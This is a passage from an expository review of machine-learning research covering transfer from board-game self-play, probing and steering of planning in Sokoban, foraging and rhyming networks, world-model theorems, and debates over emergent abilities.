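### A mathematics gain from board games

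*Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain. Training raised a model's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 24.1 to 36.6. But the "search" in the title is game-tree search, in which both players can see the whole board and there is nothing to look up.

The researchers trained programs to play four board games, including Connect4 and a simplified Othello, by having them play against themselves. Before each move, the program simulated 50 ways the game might continue. The researchers converted the program's records into short written explanations that compare the chosen move with an alternative and often give the opponent's likely reply. A language model then chose moves from the board and rules alone. A frozen copy of the model, which could read the explanation, graded the model's text piece by piece.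 This is again distillation, but the teacher is a better-informed copy of the model.

As a control, the researchers repeated the training with moves from a simple program that follows fixed rules and does no game-tree search.

| Model | Mathematics average before | After training on the rule-following program | After training on game-tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.1 | 33.9 | 36.6 |
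| Qwen3-8B, written reasoning off | 48.3 | 51.0 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, written reasoning on | 74.9 | 74.9 | 75.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 19.3 | 19.2 |

On Qwen3-4B-Base, the simple program accounts for 9.8 of the 12.5 points, which leaves at most 2.7 for game-tree search. The other models gained much less or nothing, and Qwen3-4B-Base is the only one that had not been through post-training. The game training required a final answer in a set format, so a good part of the gain may come from formatting answers correctly rather than from better reasoning. Its game-playing skill did transfer to new games, as its win rate on 15 games it had not trained on rose from 15% to 45%.

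### What decides transfer

Variety in training helps. Molfetta and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on five games and nine altered versions of each, with changed rules for scoring, openings, movement or how to win. The mathematics average reached 39.2 instead of 36.6 with the same number of training steps.

Kriz and colleagues found that their model did worse when its training lacked variety. They trained one copy on 100 mammals and another on 100 animals of all kinds. When every candidate is a mammal, asking whether the animal is a mammal gains no information, so training gave the first copy no reason to ask. On other animals, that copy did worse than the untrained model. Even on mammals, the only animals it had trained on, it did worse than the second copy.

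Narrow training can do harm that goes unnoticed because the usual score rises. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) studied agents that work with simulated apps, such as email and calendars, or by typing commands. They planted a complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to come across it. In the app tasks, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b read about a command that "returns the complete solution to this task" in 97.5% of attempts, but used it in only 0.5%. The agents did not seem to suspect a trap. A second model reviewed the runs in which an agent had ignored the solution and found none where the agent gave suspicion as its reason.

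The researchers then fine-tuned one copy of a model on the app tasks alone and another on a broader range of command-line tasks. They tested both copies on the app tasks with planted solutions.

| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved in at least one of ten | Used the planted solution in one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| App tasks only | 44.2% | 65.8% | 3.7% |
| Broader tasks | 34.5% | 69.0% | 6.3% |

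The narrow copy was well ahead with one attempt but behind with ten, which suggests that its attempts were more alike. The same reversal occurred on the original tasks, which had no planted solutions. Yue and colleagues found a similar crossover between trained models and their base models in mathematics. Research also depends on noticing something useful that one was not looking for, although these agents were not doing web research.

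For training to carry over, two tasks also have to share a skill, and it is hard to tell whether they do just by looking at them. Momentè, Shopnil and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games*, fine-tuned copies of a model on 15 roles in nine games, such as asking the questions in a guessing game or describing a grid of characters to a partner. They then tested how well each copy played the other roles. For some roles, training on a different game helped more than training on the game itself, and spatial games often helped with purely verbal ones. In several cases, training on one role helped with a second, but training on the second made the model worse at the first. The study by He and colleagues found a similar asymmetry between single steps and compound tasks.

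Momentè and colleagues also compared how training had changed each copy's parameters. The similarity of these changes barely predicted which games would help each other. Resemblance between tasks may not predict this any better, since Mastermind improved only a little from training that included Wordle. A search agent that has to calculate or make careful deductions from what it finds probably has a better chance of improving at mathematics than one that only has to find a name, but this needs testing.

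Training can also make a model lose skills it already had, even on the task it is training for. *Agentic-OPD* (2026) follows a small model through 500 steps of GRPO on HotpotQA, saving a copy every five steps. Later copies failed on some questions that earlier copies had answered correctly, and the gap widened as training went on. Some of the earlier answers must have been lucky, since collecting the successes of 100 copies is much like giving one model 100 attempts. But the best single copy fell short of the copies' combined record in all five areas the study examined.

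An outcome reward on search tasks does not measure skills that those tasks do not use. An update that improves the agent's queries can therefore make its algebra worse, and little counteracts this except the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The specialist teachers in the Yuanbao training provided a separate signal for mathematics, code, science and logic while the agent practised searching.

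## Evidence of planning inside networks that were given no planner

An agent's scores and transcripts show what it did, but different processes can produce the same actions. In the archive problem, a fixed rule scored as well as planning. Changing the problem helps distinguish the two, but a large enough set of habits could cover the changed versions too. A written plan doesn't prove that the agent planned its search either, since it may write one and then choose its queries in some other way. Some researchers have therefore looked inside the network. The clearest experiments use simpler tasks than web research: solving a box-pushing puzzle, playing a survival game and writing the second line of a rhyming couplet.

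### Reading a network's activity and changing it

Between its input and its output, a neural network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. A probe is a small separate program that researchers train to predict something from them. The simplest kind, a linear probe, gives each possible answer k a score

score for k = wₖ · g

where g is a list of activations and wₖ a list of weights. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and picks the answer with the highest score. To fit the weights, researchers record an agent's activations along with what it did later. If the probe can then predict the agent's later moves in new runs, the activations contain information about the agent's future.

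This doesn't yet show planning. The probe might work out the answer by itself, so researchers keep it simple and compare it with a probe that gets only the network's input. A network can also carry information without using it. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a program that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, though the task requires no planning.

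An intervention tests whether the information matters. Researchers change the activations while the network is running and check whether its behaviour changes as expected. With a linear probe they can add the weights themselves,

g′ = g + wₖ

which raises the score for answer k. If the agent then acts as though k were its plan, the activations were helping to cause its behaviour. Any disturbance might change what an agent does, so the usual control is to add random numbers of similar size.

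### Planning in Sokoban

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) applies both tests to an agent that plays Sokoban. The player moves around an eight-by-eight grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. It can't pull boxes, so a single wrong push, such as one into a corner, can make the level unsolvable. The agent loses 0.01 points per step, gains 1 for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing one off, and gains 10 for finishing the level, with no direct reward for planning.

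The agent's network has three layers of memory, each storing 32 numbers for every square of the board, and it runs three rounds of computation before each move. The agent is "model-free", meaning it has no separate component for predicting what a move will do, and nobody gave it a procedure for game-tree search. DeepMind's MuZero, by contrast, learns a model of its game and uses it to run a game-tree search. After 250 million moves of training, the agent solved 97.3% of new levels. Other researchers, who introduced this type of network in 2019, had already reported that it behaved as if it were planning.

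Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. They guessed that a plan in Sokoban would consist of the direction from which the player will next step onto each square and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible value for both. These values depend on the rest of the game, so the researchers filled them in afterwards.

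For each square, the probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer of the agent's memory holds for that square, yet it predicted both facts far better than a probe given the board itself. Adding the numbers for the eight neighbouring squares hardly helped, which suggests that the agent stores its intentions for a square in that square's part of memory. The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, mostly form connected routes from boxes to targets. They often show a complete solution very early in the game, though some arrows are missing or wrong.

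The researchers also watched the arrows change between rounds of computation. Routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In one level, the first route took a box down a corridor to the nearest target. This short route was impossible because the box would have blocked the corridor, so the player couldn't have got behind it to push it sideways. Within a few rounds, a longer route that worked replaced it.

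Bush and colleagues take such revisions as signs that the agent evaluates its plans. This is the weakest part of their case because it rests on selected examples, many from levels they designed to make plans easy to see. A network that had learned to recognise blocked corridors might make the same correction without predicting what would happen in this corridor.

Giving the agent extra time to compute provides broader evidence of planning. The researchers made the agent stand still for five turns at the start of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 more rounds of computation. The probes' predictions of its later moves improved over those rounds, although the board had not changed. The agent also solved more of the harder levels with this extra time. An agent that mapped each board straight to a move would gain nothing from waiting. Among copies of the agent saved early in training, those that benefited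 reliably from waiting were the ones in which the probes could already decode the plan well.

For the interventions, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, either for the player or for a box. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. To start it on the long route, the researchers added the weights for "never" to the squares on the short route and the weights for one direction to a single square. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

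| Layer changed | Player's route, probe weights | Player's route, random numbers | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random numbers sometimes worked too, and their success varied widely from one set to another, so the size of the advantage is uncertain in some cases. In the third layer, the advantage is very large for both kinds of route. The researchers changed only one square on the long route, and the agent filled in the rest. This is hard to explain if the activations merely recorded a decision the network had made elsewhere.

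### Other networks and another game

The three-layer network suits Sokoban unusually well because its memory has the same layout as the board. Bush and colleagues also tried three other networks on the puzzle, including one with a single layer and nine rounds of computation per move, and one with nine layers and one round. In both of these, they could read plans with probes and change them with interventions. The single-layer agent was weaker, solving 84.9% of new levels. Waiting five turns let it solve only 0.8% more of the medium-difficulty levels, compared with 5.3% more for the nine-layer agent.

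The third was a ResNet, a common design for processing images, with 24 blocks and no memory from one move to the next. Its plan developed from block to block instead of from round to round. Predictions of box movements improved until about the tenth block, and predictions of the player's movements until about the sixteenth. The researchers show this process for four levels, and in two of them the ResNet had a working plan by the tenth block. Interventions also succeeded, though the researchers had to make the added weights four times as large.

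The evidence from Mini PacMan, a game in which the player eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it, is much weaker. The probe for the player's direction, which had worked in Sokoban, worked poorly here. After some experimentation, the researchers could read which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps, but trying several targets until one works makes a chance finding more likely. They call these results very preliminary and report no interventions for this game. They write that it is still unknown whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

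Sokoban also differs from research in that the whole board is visible from the start, so the agent has to work out what its moves will do but never has to gather information.

### Foraging in a partly hidden world

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied a task closer to information gathering. Their game, ForageWorld, takes place in an arena of 96 by 96 squares, of which the agent sees a window of 9 by 11. It has to find lakes to drink from and cows to eat, sleep when it is tired, and avoid predators. Cows appear at fixed places and run out locally when the agent eats them, so it has to leave and come back later. Each game uses a new arena. At every step the agent receives

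0.1 × [1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5)]

where "sign" is 1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. That makes 0.5 when all four levels are above 5, which is half their maximum, and 0.3 when one is below. Exploring and remembering earn nothing directly.

The agent is again model-free, with a memory of 512 numbers that it updates at every step. In a new arena, trained agents first walked in widening loops around their starting point, then returned to food patches they had found, often by direct routes. They tended to choose patches where they had eaten less, seen more cows and met fewer predators. Agents without memory got stuck in small loops and died much sooner. Early in training, agents stayed near the start for long periods, but after about 20,000 training updates they abruptly began to travel much further.

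An agent that explores first and uses what it found later may be planning, or it may be following a rule such as "walk in widening loops, then go back to good patches". Both would produce much the same behaviour, so Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained probes on the agent's memory. The probes could estimate the agent's position relative to its starting point better than chance for 50 to 100 steps into the past and future.

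Being able to read an agent's future from its memory is weaker evidence of planning here than in Sokoban. An agent halfway along a path to a lake will probably be near the lake 50 steps later, whether or not it compared the lake with other options. The researchers also only read the memory, and did not intervene to test whether the agent used what the probes found there.

Alongside the reward, the researchers also trained the agent to predict its own position relative to its starting point. When they removed this second objective, the probes did no better than chance, so the ability to track position was taught directly, at least in the form the probes could read. Agents trained without the objective did worse in large arenas but moved in much the same patterns, so the looping and returning don't seem to depend on it. The foraging strategy did emerge without being rewarded, but the best evidence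 of planning behind it would have been the probes' findings about position, which depended on the second objective.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, often picks out possible rhyming words before it starts the second line of a couplet. Language models write one piece of text at a time, so it could instead have improvised the line and picked a rhyme only at the last word. The researchers trained a second network to imitate Haiku's internal computations using 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as a particular word. The researchers could trace which features influenced which, then strengthen or suppress them in Haiku itself.

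The main example begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and Haiku continues "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed both and strengthened a feature for "green", the final word changed, but only if they intervened at the line break. The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce "like", and suppressing "rabbit" led Haiku to write towards "habit" instead.

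In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers strengthened either "rabbit" or "green", and Haiku ended the line with that word in 70% of cases. One poem opens with a silver moon casting its gentle light. Its second line originally ended in "night", but when the researchers strengthened "green", Haiku wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The new line made sense and led up to "green", even though the word didn't rhyme.

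The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Perhaps Haiku doesn't always plan, or perhaps the features missed some of its plans. The researchers also say that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. Although Haiku had two candidate words active at once, the experiment doesn't show that it compared the lines they would lead to. It shows the model choosing a word early and writing a line that leads to it, which is part of planning.

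Next-word prediction can encourage planning even without a separate reward for it. Many poets choose a rhyme before they finish the line, so a network that guesses the rhyme early should be better at predicting the words that lead up to it.

### How far the rhyme result extends

In 2026, several groups looked for planning in models that anyone can download. Hanna and Ameisen counted a model as planning only if the same internal activity caused it both to produce a particular later word and to write a context that suits that word. They began with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" because "accountant" comes next. Among Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest reliably wrote "an" where it was needed, and the two smallest always wrote "a". Suppressing the features for the coming noun made the correct "an" less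 likely, and strengthening them in models that had failed often corrected the mistake. A word the model has yet to write can therefore influence the one before it, though this is planning only one word ahead.

The evidence from couplets was weaker. The larger Qwen-3 models rhymed more than half the time and often represented a rhyming word before reaching it, but that word seldom affected the earlier part of the line. These models therefore mostly lacked the kind of planning seen in Haiku.

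Two other studies are more positive, partly because they test for less. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It tests whether a model represents a family of rhymes at the end of the first line, and whether words in the second line make such a rhyme easier to reach. Choosing the sound "-ight" in advance is a less specific plan than choosing the word "night". In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), probes at the line break predicted the coming rhyme much better than probes on ordinary text predicted a word equally far ahead. The rhyme was easier to read from the line break in larger models. But as with the program that counts in twos, finding the information with a probe does not show that the model uses it.

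The most direct challenge comes from *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026). Jacopin repeated the intervention at different positions in the prompt, using seven combinations of four open models (0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters) and several published sets of features. In each, the intervention worked at only one position, as it had in Haiku, but that position was at the very end of the prompt, next to the rhyme word. Changing the activity there can just push the model towards a word it is about to write. The intervention changed the probabilities enough to affect the text in only two of the seven combinations. When Jacopin strengthened a word at the line break instead, the model usually wrote it as the first word of the new line, without changing the rhyme.

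Jacopin found his features differently from Lindsey and colleagues, by looking for ones that directly promote rhyming words. He might therefore have missed features that represent a plan, so he also ran a test that uses no features. He replaced all of the activity at the line break with activity from a nearly identical poem that called for a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. If these small models had stored a plan at the line break, the replacement should have changed the rhyme in far more lines. They can do without a stored plan because they can still use the earlier lines to find a rhyme when they reach the last word.

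Jacopin calls his result a boundary condition, not a refutation, because Haiku is probably hundreds of times larger than his models. This is a fair reading, and it fits Hanna and Ameisen's finding that planning increases with model size. But the strongest evidence still comes from one company's model and features, which outsiders cannot use to check it.

### What a flexible agent must know

These experiments examine particular networks, but *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about any agent that can reach enough different goals, however it works inside. The paper defines a world model as an estimate of the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a, taken in situation s, leads to situation s′.

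The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of situations and at least two actions. The agent can see which situation it is in and can get from any situation to any other, and the probabilities never change. The agent doesn't choose at random. Its goals are sequences of up to n steps, such as "reach this situation, then take that action", or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can then work out each probability with an error of at most

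√[ 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

where P is the true probability.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door 30% of the time. Before pulling the lever 20 times, the agent presses a red button to bet that the door will open at most k times, or a blue button to bet that it will open more than k times. If k is 5, blue is the better bet, with a 58% chance of success. If k is 6, red is better, with 61%. An agent that always picks the better bet switches from blue to red between these values, and an observer who knows nothing about the door can infer from the switch that it opens about 30% of the time.

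With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.10 for goals of 51 steps and 0.03 for goals of 501 steps. Even if δ is 0.9, so that the agent may do only a tenth as well as possible, the error for goals of 501 steps is at most about 0.09. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover, because the error can be larger than the probability. With P = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the error for goals of 51 steps is at most about 0.02, twice the probability.

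No real agent is likely to meet the condition for every goal. Richens and colleagues tested agents in a random world of 20 situations and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which makes the guarantee useless. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The result does not apply to short-sighted agents. For goals that must be met immediately after the first action, Richens and colleagues construct an agent that chooses perfectly, yet the probabilities can't be inferred from its choices. Such an agent may have a world model but doesn't need one. Likewise, in the archive problem, knowing what an index leads to is useless to an agent that looks only one step ahead.

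The original theorem does not cover search agents, because they see very little of the web at a time. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to worlds that are partly or completely hidden, and to agents that choose at random, provided that δ is below one half. The extension is weaker than it sounds, because the agent in the proof makes one informed choice at the start and can then move at random, and it may reach its goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes points out that if goals referred only to what the agent can observe, the agent might not need to know the world behind its observations.

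Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that a world model exists in the agent's choices, not that the agent uses it to plan. An agent could satisfy the theorem by looking up its actions in an enormous table that lists the best next action for every goal and every history. An observer could still recover the probabilities of each action's outcomes from the agent's choices. Whoever filled in the table must have had that knowledge or gained it by trial and error, but the agent would not compare any options when it acted. A real network is too small to hold such a table for a complicated world, so it likely does some computation when it chooses an action. The theorem does not establish whether that computation is planning, which depends on what happens inside the network.

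## Why some abilities seem to appear suddenly

Only the largest of the Qwen-3 models that Hanna and Ameisen tested reliably wrote "an" when the next word should be "accountant". Many abilities show this pattern, with small models failing and a large one succeeding, and researchers disagree about what happens in between. Models may change abruptly as they grow, or they may improve steadily in ways the test doesn't detect until they are large.

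### The jumps of 2022

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) plotted jumps like those Wei and Bommasani described, using eight tasks and five families of language model (each family is one design at several sizes). The table shows where four of the abilities appeared.

| Task | Model | Parameters | Operations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2 × 10²² |
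| MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers | Gopher | 280 billion | 5 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context, a test of word meanings | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

When the largest GPT-3 model failed the last task, its developers suspected the model's design or its training objective, and suggested trying a different design. PaLM succeeded with the same basic design and far more computation.

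Wei and colleagues themselves suspected that scoring could make gradual progress look like a jump, because some tasks gave credit only for a completely correct answer. On six tasks they also measured the loss on the correct answer, which improved even among small models whose scores were close to chance. But they thought strict scoring was an incomplete explanation at best, partly because jumps also occurred on tasks where the model only had to pick an option.

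### What a strict score hides

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo turned that doubt into a general objection in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Suppose an answer takes ten steps, all ten must be right, and mistakes in different steps are independent. The chance of a correct answer is then the accuracy of one step raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per step | Average mistakes in ten steps | Whole answer correct |
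|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

The model makes steadily fewer mistakes from row to row, but anyone who marks only whole answers sees it go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding. A small test makes the start of the curve look even flatter. At a step accuracy of 0.50, the model gets about one answer in a thousand right, so it will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten.

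The general version assumes that the loss on each piece of text falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, following (N/c)^α, where c is a constant and α is negative. For an answer of L pieces,

accuracy ≈ [ exp(−(N/c)^α) ]^L

This formula changes smoothly, but if L is large, accuracy stays near zero until the loss per piece has fallen to a few times 1/L, and then climbs quickly. Gaps between model sizes add to the effect. The GPT-3 models that outsiders could query in early 2023 had 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. The largest was 26 times the size of the next, so a steady rise between those two would look like a step.

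Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea by having these models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they graded each four- or five-digit answer as entirely right or wrong, the ability seemed to appear suddenly as the models got larger. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of pieces of text to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test problems, they found that even the smallest model got whole answers right more often than chance.

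The researchers next went through BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found possible jumps under at most 5 of its 39 preferred scores. In a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, over 92% appeared under two scores, exact match and the multiple-choice grade. The multiple-choice grade gives full credit if the correct option has the highest probability and none otherwise. With two options, a model whose probability for the correct one rises from 0.49 to 0.51 goes from no credit to full credit. Under the Brier score, which here is the squared gap between that probability and 1, its error falls only from 0.26 to 0.24. When the researchers rescored Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, the models' jumps disappeared.

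Researchers have also produced these jumps deliberately. Networks got steadily better at recognising handwritten digits as they grew, but the ability seemed to appear suddenly when the score gave credit only for getting several digits right together.

The count of BIG-Bench scores is less convincing than these experiments because it depends on a formula for what counts as a jump. The formula divides the total rise by the typical step between neighbouring models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The total rise is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the result of 8.5 is too low to count, although most people would call the last step a jump. The survey also lists tasks, such as transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, that it considers discontinuous regardless of the formula's result.

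Schaeffer went further in public than the paper did. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), he says of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". The paper concludes only that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and explicitly does not deny that language models can have such abilities.

The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is untrue. If the ten steps always succeeded or failed together, a step accuracy of 0.80 would give 80% correct answers instead of 11%. Real answers fall in between. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that success depends mostly on a small share of key pieces, about 9% of ordinary text by one measure. A long answer may therefore contain far fewer risky steps than its length suggests, and its accuracy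 would rise less steeply as step accuracy improves.

### The whole answer still matters

A smoother score is useful to a researcher who wants to follow progress, but often not to the person who needs the answer. If the correct sum is 7,749 and a model gives 1,749, the answer is one edit away from correct but off by 6,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) makes a similar point about unscrambling words, where token edit distance distinguished poorly between easy and hard questions and did not closely track exact match, which is probably what people care about.

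The same steady improvement can therefore cause an abrupt practical change. Someone who needs a ten-step calculation to be right nine times in ten can't rely on a model that gets each step right 90% of the time, but can rely on one that does so 99% of the time. Steady improvement in step accuracy may make this change easier to forecast, but the change is just as large for the user.

### Same size, different outcome

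Some jumps remain when researchers measure performance differently. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on MMLU and a Chinese counterpart by accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. All three measures started to improve once the pretraining loss fell below about the same value. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), the researchers therefore proposed defining emergence by pretraining loss instead of model size.

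A task can also require a network of a minimum size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a network cannot solve at a given difficulty unless it has enough layers. Changing how the task is scored would not turn that failure into partial success at the whole task, though the network might still improve at simpler parts.

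Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer a third explanation, based on chance in training. A model starts with random parameter values and sees its training examples in random order. Researchers usually train one model of each size, so they can't tell how much of the result was luck. Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly failed.

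As size increased, the most common outcome switched abruptly from failure to success, but the share of models that succeeded rose gradually, as did the average accuracy of the successful ones. Suppose the chance of success is 20%, 50% and 80% at three sizes. Someone who trains one model of each size has a 64% chance of seeing failure followed by lasting success. The jump would be real for those models, but chance would determine whether it came at the second size or the third, with each equally likely.

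The two groups remained when the researchers scored each answer by the loss on its worst digit, which changes continuously, so strict marking did not create them. One change with model size was abrupt. Models with a single layer never learned to add longer numbers, however wide they were, although they were perfect on the lengths they had trained on. Successful models appeared once there was enough capacity, for instance at three layers, even though most models of that size still failed.

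Training a large model from scratch many times would cost too much, so Zhao, Qin and colleagues took a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, and trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU made up 5% of the text, most copies scored near zero. At 10%, some copies still scored near zero while others reached at least 25%, the level of random guessing. Above 20%, all copies were around that level or better. A model with 1.5 billion parameters was already reliable at 10%. The models mostly gained the ability to answer in the multiple-choice format, which is a much smaller achievement than the broad language understanding the exam is named for.

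The third task was to turn English statements into questions. The training examples fitted two rules: move the main verb's auxiliary to the front, or move whichever auxiliary comes first. The rules give different results for "The unicorn that can fly does sleep", which the second rule turns into "Can the unicorn that fly does sleep?" Among six-layer models trained on the same mixture, most got every such test sentence right, but some had learned the second rule and got every one wrong.

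### Induction heads

To find out what changes during a jump, researchers have looked for mechanisms they can watch form. The best-known is the induction head. Most language models are transformers, networks whose layers each contain several attention heads. For each piece of text, a head weights the earlier pieces and draws information from them in proportion to those weights.

An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat". This takes two heads in different layers. The first records, at each word, which word came before it. The second finds where that record matches the current word, "cat", and raises the probability of the word at that position, "sat". The procedure also works on random strings, so it doesn't rely on a memorised list of common phrases.

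*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training. It measured how much better each model predicted the 500th piece of a text than the 50th, which shows how well the model uses what it has already read. This advantage rose from below 0.15 early in training to about 0.4, which means the model gave the correct piece roughly one and a half times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Nearly all of the rise came between 2.5 and 5 billion pieces of training text. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the change left a visible bump in the overall loss.

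In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at completing "Dursleys" when the name had already appeared. They became worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had always followed "Mrs" until then. We would expect this mistake from a mechanism that repeats earlier text.

One-layer models never went through the change, because the two heads it requires must be in different layers. When Olsson and colleagues altered the design so that a single head could do the work of both, one-layer models acquired the ability and deeper models acquired it sooner. Removing induction heads from small attention-only models removed almost all of their advantage in predicting later text over earlier text. For large models, the evidence was only correlational, in some cases drawn from as few as 15 points in training. Other abilities that depend on combining layers may have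 appeared at the same time.

The change may be abrupt partly because the ability needs two parts. A record of the previous word is of little use until another head looks for it, just as the index in the archive problem is useful only to someone who then opens the right archive. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that in a simplified transformer, the time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the length of the text, so doubling the length makes the wait about four times as long.

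### Fifty training histories

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied random starts and attention together. They used Pythia, a set of open language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They chose five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starts at each. Each run lasted 143,000 training steps and has 154 saved copies, most of them 1,000 steps apart.

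One test gave the model a string of text followed by the same string without its last piece. A model passed if it rated the missing piece as the most likely to come next. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million passed by the end of training, but some of the smaller models never did. Models of the same size gained this ability at very different times, though larger models gained it earlier on average.

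Because "highest probability" is a strict criterion, the researchers also plotted the probability of the correct piece. That probability stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. This rules out the simplest version of the mirage argument for this task. The model may still have improved slowly beforehand, because a rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 is a hundredfold improvement that would hardly show on such a plot.

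They then tried to make the ability appear earlier. For each run, they took the first saved copy that could do the task and the copy saved just before it. They gave both the same text, recorded which parts of it each attention head in the later copy attended to, and forced the matching head in the earlier copy to attend to the same parts, leaving the rest of that copy unchanged. After trying the heads one at a time, they picked the 16 that most raised the probability of the correct answer and changed them together. This recovered most of the difference between the two copies.

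The earlier copy therefore already had most of what it needed, but its attention was on the wrong parts of the text. In the repetition task, two of the important heads had changed from spreading their attention almost evenly to following clear patterns. One attended to the previous piece of text and the other to the piece to be copied, much like the pair in an induction head.

Three other tasks gave similar results: finishing a word that had appeared earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and working out that if John gives something away in a scene with Mary, Mary receives it. Larger models again tended to acquire the abilities sooner.

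The main weakness is that each test used a single example, and the researchers chose the 16 heads by their effect on that example. When they tried several examples of the repetition task, the ability appeared at different times for different ones. The sets of important heads overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% for heads picked at random. The models seem to use some of the same heads for different examples, but they don't acquire a general skill all at once.

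An artificial task made the role of attention clearer. The input was 16 digits, each 0 or 1. Each output digit depended on whether three particular input positions held an odd or even number of 1s, and the network had to discover which three. Its loss stayed flat for long periods, then dropped when it found the positions for another output digit. With eight relevant positions instead of three, the network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers nudged its attention towards the correct positions, it learned the task in under 1,000 steps, so the main difficulty was finding the positions rather than learning the calculation.

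*Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) supports the idea of hidden preparation. Its models gradually learn useful internal features before they suddenly master the whole task. Until then, they do badly on both training examples and new ones, unlike in grokking, where a model first memorises its training examples and only much later becomes able to solve new ones.

### Many small jumps and a smooth curve

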